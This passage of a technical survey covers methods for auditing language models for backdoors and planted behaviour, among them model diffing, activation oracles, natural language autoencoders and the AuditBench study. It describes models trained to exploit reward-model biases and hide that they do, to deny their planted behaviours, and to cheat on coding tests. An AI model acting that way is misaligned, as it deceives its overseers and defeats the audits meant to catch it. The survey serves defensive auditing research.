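The models share the strength fⱼ, but each has its own vector dⱼ for the feature and its own constants b. Training adjusts the vectors to make the rebuilt activations accurate. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the original model's vector should shrink to zero. The usual score is

Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖ − ‖dⱼ(original)‖) / (the larger of the two lengths)]

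A feature scores 0.5 if its vectors in the two models are equal, and 1 if its vector in the original model is zero. An auditor would look for suspicious features among those with scores near 1.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these features are not new. The original crosscoder keeps most feature strengths at zero by penalising fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(original)‖ + ‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖), and this penalty can erase a feature that the original model does use.

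Suppose a concept has a strength of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the original. Suppose also that fⱼ is 1 and that a vector of length a adds a penalty of 0.8a to the squared error. The loss is then (0.3 − a)² + 0.8a for the original model, which is lowest at a = 0, and (1 − a)² + 0.8a for the fine-tuned model, which is lowest at a = 0.6. With lengths of 0 and 0.6, Δ is 1 and the concept looks entirely new.

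The penalty also allows duplicates, because it is the same for one shared feature as for two separate features, one for each model, that activate together. The crosscoder can therefore represent a concept that both models share as if each model had its own.

Minder and colleagues check for both errors by calculating what multiple of the fine-tuned model's vector best fits each model's real activations. In the example, the best multiples are 0.3/0.6 for the original model and 1/0.6 for the fine-tuned one. Their ratio is 0.3, so the concept was already present in the original model. A truly new feature would have a ratio near zero.

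In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original type of crosscoder flagged 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but the check showed that most were affected by one of the errors. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features and doesn't penalise vector length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

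Crosscoders still produce false positives. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many features flagged as exclusive to one model correspond to concepts both models share, even when the crosscoder reserves space for exclusive features.

Misses are a greater concern for security. A crosscoder gains most by rebuilding what is common in the training text, so it has little reason to spend a feature on a small, rare change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that existing crosscoders consistently failed to recover the features behind narrowly trained behaviours. They added a second training goal, which is to minimise

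‖(h(fine-tuned) − h(original)) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(original))‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features set aside for differences, so shared features can't absorb the change. Both models are also run on answers that each generated to random prompts, which makes behavioural differences more common in the data.

The researchers tested this on ten models with planted false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a hidden preference. They took the three most one-sided features in each model and added them to or subtracted them from its activations as it generated text, which reliably strengthened or weakened the planted behaviour. The method performed about as well as plain activation differences. Its training text included the fine-tuning data by default. An auditor may not have that data, but Kassem and colleagues found that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. As in the 33-model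 study, none of the test models had a backdoor.

Comparing the models' written answers may work just as well in some cases. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked to compare the answers did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which build a similar dictionary for one model. But comparing answers can't find behaviour that never appears in them.

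If no trusted original exists, an auditor could compare the suspect model with an unrelated one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B in this way. However, models from different developers will differ in many ways that have nothing to do with tampering.

### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train the oracle from a copy of the original model. They give it a question containing placeholder tokens, rescale the activations they want to explain to the size the oracle normally handles, and add them at the placeholder positions. The million training examples include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before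 or after a passage. All the training activations come from the original model, so the oracle has to generalise when an auditor uses it on a fine-tuned one.

One test used 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. Ordinary chat made up 90% of their training data, because narrow training leaves traces that are easy to detect. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

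Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle activation differences from models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the bad advice. This matched the earlier method and was slightly better than chat alone. Activation differences can therefore retain some information after equal mixing, though perhaps little more than the topic.

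Activation oracles often guess wrongly, and they are not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on questions, which can also suggest their own answers. It trains two copies of the model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor receives only the text, so the text has to contain the information used to reconstruct h. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

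Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. The two copies could have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, which is evidence against this. A more serious problem is that the verbaliser made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and further training did not lower that rate. Its claims about themes were more reliable than those about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

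The method has helped find a real fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the model began its answer, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

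### A model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. It was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the odd behaviors all came from Haiku's knowledge of these biases.

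Three of four human teams found the hidden objective in the original exercise by Marks and colleagues in 2025. Later, automated agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on generic text. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the planted documents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new test in which the tools were trained only on generic text. Agents with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the new tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

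This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. If each run had an independent 12% chance of success, ten runs would find the motive at least once about 72% of the time, and the auditor would then have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from a tool trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model covered individual biases but not reward models.

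When agents could search the pretraining data that contained the planted documents, they found the fictional study almost immediately, and the new tool added no benefit. An auditor who has the data should probably search it first.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, the broadest comparison of auditing tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four models to have each behaviour, two on 40,000 documents describing it and two on 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. One model of each pair then received mild training against admitting the behaviour, and the other received stronger training that also penalised admissions.

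An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The table shows how the average success rate changed when the agent also had one of five internal tools. These were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts middle-layer activations into predicted words.

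| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admissions | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mild | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Mild | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The tools behind these averages performed very differently. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. In the first row of the table, steering lowered success by 11 points, which implies that the other four tools averaged about 51%. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but autoencoders helped in particular cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14.

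The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the suspect model's responses, without reading its activations. When the prompts were raw text for the suspect model to continue, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. But these tools helped little on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on those models.

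In one behaviour that resembled a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. A likely reason is that most of them read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, which probably did not trigger the behaviour. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the mildly trained models write the user's side of a conversation. The generated text included users from Anthropic, which gave the agent a condition to test.

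Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may still be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. The results also depend on the agent's skill. In one case, the autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked only generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

### Asking the model itself

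The models in AuditBench often described their planted behaviour when asked directly. After they were trained not to admit it, they did so far less often, although the behaviour remained. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model has no planted behaviour, since anyone who can plant one can probably also train the model to deny it. Admissions need checking too, because honesty steering produced false ones.

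A model can also omit the real cause of its answer without being trained to hide it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's explanations did. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. This produced more odd answers than a random change of the same kind, but the effect was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

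None of these experiments tests whether a model can name the trigger of its own backdoor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it might be unable to, even when other internal methods could detect the trigger. If so, tools that put activations into words could also fail.

Developers nevertheless have a growing reason to use internal tools, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Some of these tools require so much computation that developers can't use them widely. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so its creators consider it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a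 simpler tool, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts with a single linear calculation at each layer. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

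## What weight an explanation can carry as a security check

An auditor may have reason to doubt an explanation that a developer can trust. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it is in a cooperative setting. It gains nothing from a misleading explanation, and if one method is unhelpful, it can try another. A bank that explains why it refused a loan is in an adversarial setting, because the applicant may use the explanation to prove discrimination.

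A developer looking for an honest mistake, such as a classifier that relies on a watermark, is looking for something nobody tried to hide. An auditor checking for a backdoor has to assume that someone did try to hide it, since the supplier may have planted it. Even an honest supplier may have trained on data that someone else poisoned, and that attacker may have prepared for the usual checks.

### Why ambiguity helps a dishonest supplier

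Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the supplier of an explanation can choose among many defensible ones. The supplier can pick the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.

Explanations of the same prediction can differ, as examples from small tables of data show. Four explanation methods gave clearly different attributions for one person's income, as predicted by a single boosted-tree model with 12 features. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.

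An explanation can attribute the same decision to different features depending on the reference data. Suppose a bank's score is the sum of income points and address points, and it rejects an applicant who has 4 for income and 2 for address. Her neighbours average 6 and 2, so Shapley values calculated against them are −2 for income and 0 for address. All applicants average 4 and 5, which gives 0 for income and −3 for address. Both calculations are correct, but a bank accused of discriminating by postcode would prefer the first because it attributes none of the rejection to her address.

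An auditor who computes the explanations herself takes three of these choices away from the supplier. The supplier still chooses the model, and that choice matters a great deal. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On breast cancer data, plots of SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. These are examples rather than measured error rates, but the second suggests that a bad model may be hard to spot from its explanations.

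Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the supplier's explanations and test the decisions directly. For example, she can look for discrimination by submitting applications she has chosen and comparing approval rates between groups. Bordt and colleagues give the same advice to an examiner who has the source code and training data, because even then there is no correct explanation to check the supplier's explanation against.

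### Replies to the argument

Explanations can save an auditor work if they are true. *XAudit* (2022) studies an auditor checking whether a model's decisions depend on a particular feature. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual can be enough. The smallest change to an input that moves it across the decision boundary is parallel to the classifier's weight vector, so any feature left unchanged has a weight of zero. But a supplier could hide the model's use of a feature by returning a single false counterfactual that leaves that feature unchanged.

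Checking whether the explanations are true can take far more data than the auditor saved. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs, decisions and explanations. Each explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within some region around one input. To test the rule, the auditor needs other inputs from that region, so the data required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region.

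That share can be tiny. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. With d features, a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data. With 20 features, that is about one input in 1.2 billion. The limits may be less severe for real data, and the analysis excludes Shapley values, which don't come with a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need access to more than predictions and explanations.

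Cryptography can also stop some of the cheating. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the supplier publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each explanation comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the supplier ran the agreed method on those weights. This prevents the supplier from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from changing the settings for particular customers. Producing a proof took up to 1.5 minutes and checking it up to 0.12 seconds, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units. The proof shows that the explanation was calculated as agreed, not that the model is safe, so an attacker can still make a compromised model give harmless-looking explanations.

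Bordt and colleagues' advice to test models directly works less well for backdoors than for discrimination. An examiner checking for discrimination knows which groups to compare, but an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no such comparison to make. The separation theorem shows that predictions on clean data may never reveal the problem, so access to the model's internals is still worth having. However, the argument does rule out treating a reassuring explanation as proof of safety, especially one from the supplier.

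### The German government's assessment

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) took a similar but milder position in January 2025. Its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) covers explanations computed after a model has made its decision, and is written for specialists, including those on the committees working out how to apply the EU's AI Act. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), an industry association's summary of the paper, the problems include that explanations can disagree with one another and can be manipulated.

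The BSI concludes that these problems make it "questionable" whether explanation methods are secure and reliable enough for assessing AI products or for technical work in consumer protection. It still considers them beneficial for discovering knowledge in research and improving models in industry. Both uses are normally cooperative, and someone who acts on a wrong explanation will often find out because the next experiment fails or the model does not improve. An assessor who approves a backdoored product may not discover the mistake until an attacker uses the backdoor.

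*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reports on 15 interviews with experts in explanation methods and certification. They thought that explanations could help developers find biases and failures. But certification depends on complete and correct information about a system, so the paper concludes that explanations are likely to have a limited effect on it. Pressure for outside assessment has grown since then. In November 2026, TÜV, the German technical inspection organisation, called for independent tests of the most advanced AI systems instead of relying on trust in their manufacturers, according to *Frontier-KI*, an article in *manage it*.

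### How many alarms would be real

Even a check that works fairly well can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose 1% of models are poisoned, and a check catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of clean models. These rates are invented, but they are more favourable than many results for explanations of clean inputs.

Out of 10,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the check flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

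80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%

An auditor who rejected every flagged model would therefore reject about 12 clean models for each poisoned one. Only 20 of the 8,930 models that pass are poisoned (0.2%), so a model that passes is safer than average, but the auditor would also certify those 20.

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of an alarm directly. It is the probability of an alarm from a poisoned model divided by the probability of one from a clean model, which here is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by this ratio, raising them from 1:99 to 8:99. In the retraining example, the check flagged about 5% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones, so the ratio was 1 and an alarm carried no weight.

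Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more attacks. If the check caught every poisoned model but flagged 10% of clean ones, only 9.2% of alarms would be real. If it caught only 80% of poisoned models but flagged 1% of clean ones, 45% of alarms would be real.

An auditor would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1%. The detector that examined how fine-tuning had changed a language model's weights flagged none of six clean models after its adjustment. At the same confidence level, that result is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 39%.

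The same arithmetic applies to monitors that look for triggers in incoming prompts. The detector for Qwen3-VL flagged every triggered prompt and 2.6% of clean ones. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, a million prompts would produce 1,000 real alarms and about 26,000 false ones, so fewer than 4% of alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the prompt to a second check, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for accusing a user of an attack.

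### Checks aimed at the same events

Several other checks address model change and poisoning more directly. The table sets out what each needs and what it can find.

| Check | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash or signature | The model file, and a trusted hash or public key | Any later change to the file | Anything wrong with the original |
| Sensitive-sample fingerprint | An intact copy, and the ability to query the remote model | Altered or substituted weights | Faults already in the copy |
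| Activation clustering | The model and its training data | Poisoned examples that the model processes differently from others in their class | Backdoors written straight into the weights, and poison that blends in |
| Transferred perturbations | The model and a few clean images | Backdoors that one image's perturbation can activate in others | Triggers that the search doesn't find |
| Records of data origin | Records kept from the time of collection | Later changes to the data, and the source of a suspect example | Poison already present at the source |

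A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. With a standard function, changing a single parameter gives a different code, so comparing two codes is an almost infallible test of whether a file has changed, and it takes little computation. A digital signature adds proof of who approved that exact file, which prevents an attacker from replacing both the model and its published hash. Neither method can establish that the model was safe to begin with, since a supplier can sign a backdoored model. Routine retraining also changes the hash, so a different code is suspicious only when the file should have stayed the same.

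A customer whose model runs on somebody else's servers can't rely on hashes, because a dishonest provider could report the hash of the original file while running a different model. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes fingerprints designed for this case. Before uploading the model, the customer uses it to create sensitive samples, which are ordinary-looking inputs altered slightly so that small changes in the weights produce visible changes in the output. Later the customer submits these samples to the remote model and compares its outputs with those of the original.

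Whether a check detects a change depends on the sample used. In the linear example from the first section, the changed weight can be detected with an input where x₂ = 1 but not with one where x₂ = 0. In a deep network, a change to the weights feeding an inactive unit may also have no effect on the output. He and colleagues therefore choose a set of samples that together activate as many units as possible.

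In tests, the fingerprints detected several kinds of tampering more than 99% of the time with fewer than ten queries. Because the samples resemble normal inputs, the provider can't easily recognise them and answer with the original model. An alarm means only that the model is different. The provider may have quietly compressed it to save money, which is a breach of contract but not a backdoor. Checking a service that adds randomness to its outputs would need a statistical comparison, which takes more queries.

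Hashes and fingerprints don't help if the training data was poisoned from the start. Activation clustering searches that data for poison. The developer runs the training examples through the finished model, records the activity in one of its last layers, and groups the examples in each class by similar activity. If an attacker has added a trigger to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, the model may classify the real speed limit signs by their numbers and the poisoned pictures by the trigger, so the class splits in two. A class can also split for harmless reasons, such as containing both day and night photographs, so someone has to inspect the groups. A few hundred poisoned documents among millions could be too few to form a visible group.

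Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, note that activation clustering requires the training data, which the buyer of a model often lacks. Their detector needs only the model and a few clean images. For each image, it searches for a small change that makes the model give the wrong answer, then applies the same change to the other images. A change tailored to one image often fails on another in a clean network, but in a backdoored network the search may find something close to the trigger, which works on nearly all of them.

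They compute two scores. If δⱼ is the perturbation found for image j, then

fool rate = share of pairs (i, j) for which f(xᵢ + δⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ)

where f gives the predicted class. Fool concentration is the largest share of pairs in which the perturbation moves an image into one particular class. The table gives the scores for networks trained on Fashion MNIST. The last two triggers alter one or three pixels in a way that no linear rule can separate from clean images.

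| Trigger | Fool rate, convolutional | Concentration, convolutional | Fool rate, fully connected | Concentration, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Checkerboard | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Watermark | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Three pixels | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| One pixel | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Each score perfectly separates the poisoned networks from the clean ones, but the comparison includes only two clean networks, so the false alarm rate is almost unknown. Measuring a false alarm rate of around 1% requires on the order of 1,000 models. Each of the first three rounds of TrojAI, a US government benchmark for backdoor detection, supplies at least that many for training a detector.

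The experiment also shows another way linear models are easier to protect. When Huster and Ekwedike planted the three-pixel trigger in a logistic regression, its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 67%, so an ordinary test would have revealed that something was wrong. The convolutional network learned the same trigger and lost only one percentage point, from 92% to 91%.

This detector uses the same materials as an explanation of clean images, but it searches beyond those images for problems. A search that tried 50 random brightness settings would almost certainly find the two-pixel trigger described earlier, but not the ten-pixel one, so a negative result doesn't guarantee that the model is clean either.

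Records of data origin cover the training data, before there is a model to explain. For each part of the data, a developer records the source, the collection date, a hash and any later changes. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, by Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of the BSI (2020), already treated documentation as one aspect of protecting a model's integrity. If somebody swaps a file after collection, its hash no longer matches. The records don't reveal poison that an attacker posted on a public website before the developer copied it, because the file hasn't changed since collection and its recorded source is correct.

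A supplier could also keep complete records of a dataset that it didn't train the model on. Yadav and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs of training as a remedy for models corrupted during training. Such a proof could show that the finished weights came from a recorded dataset and training procedure. An auditor would then know that she was inspecting the right data, but she would still have to find any poison in it.

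For changes in incoming data, the plain drift tests described earlier serve the same purpose as these checks. They detected some harmful drifts that the attribution monitor missed.

### Investigating an alarm

Explanations are more useful after another check has raised an alarm, partly because a larger share of the models left to examine are poisoned. Suppose a backdoor detector catches 80% of poisoned models and flags 1% of clean ones. It flags 179 of the 10,000 models, and 80 of those are poisoned. An auditor then applies the explanation check, with its original error rates, to these 179 models. It flags 64 of the poisoned models and about 10 of the clean ones, so about 87% of its alarms are real, compared with 7.5% when it screened every model.

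This assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently. If an unusual but harmless training run sets off both, the second alarm adds less evidence. The auditor also can't dismiss the first alarm just because the explanation looks normal. Of the roughly 105 models that pass the explanation check, 16 (about 15%) are poisoned, which is far too many to approve.

An investigation may also provide a better input to explain, because a message flagged by a monitor, or a prompt that led a user to report a bizarre answer, may contain the trigger. Attribution can then suggest which word or patch is responsible, as it did in the Qwen3-VL experiment. The investigator can test that suggestion without trusting the explanation, by adding the suspected trigger to clean inputs and removing it from the original input. If the behaviour appears and disappears with the trigger, she has direct evidence of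 a backdoor.

Training-data attribution can take the search further back by giving the investigator a list of suspect examples. Records of data origin may show that many of them came from one supplier or website. Retraining without that source tests whether it was responsible. A wrong explanation at any of these stages wastes time, but the test that follows should expose it.

Anthropic's investigation of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 began with answers in the wrong language. Explanations of those answers pointed to the training data, and the investigators then found badly translated examples there.
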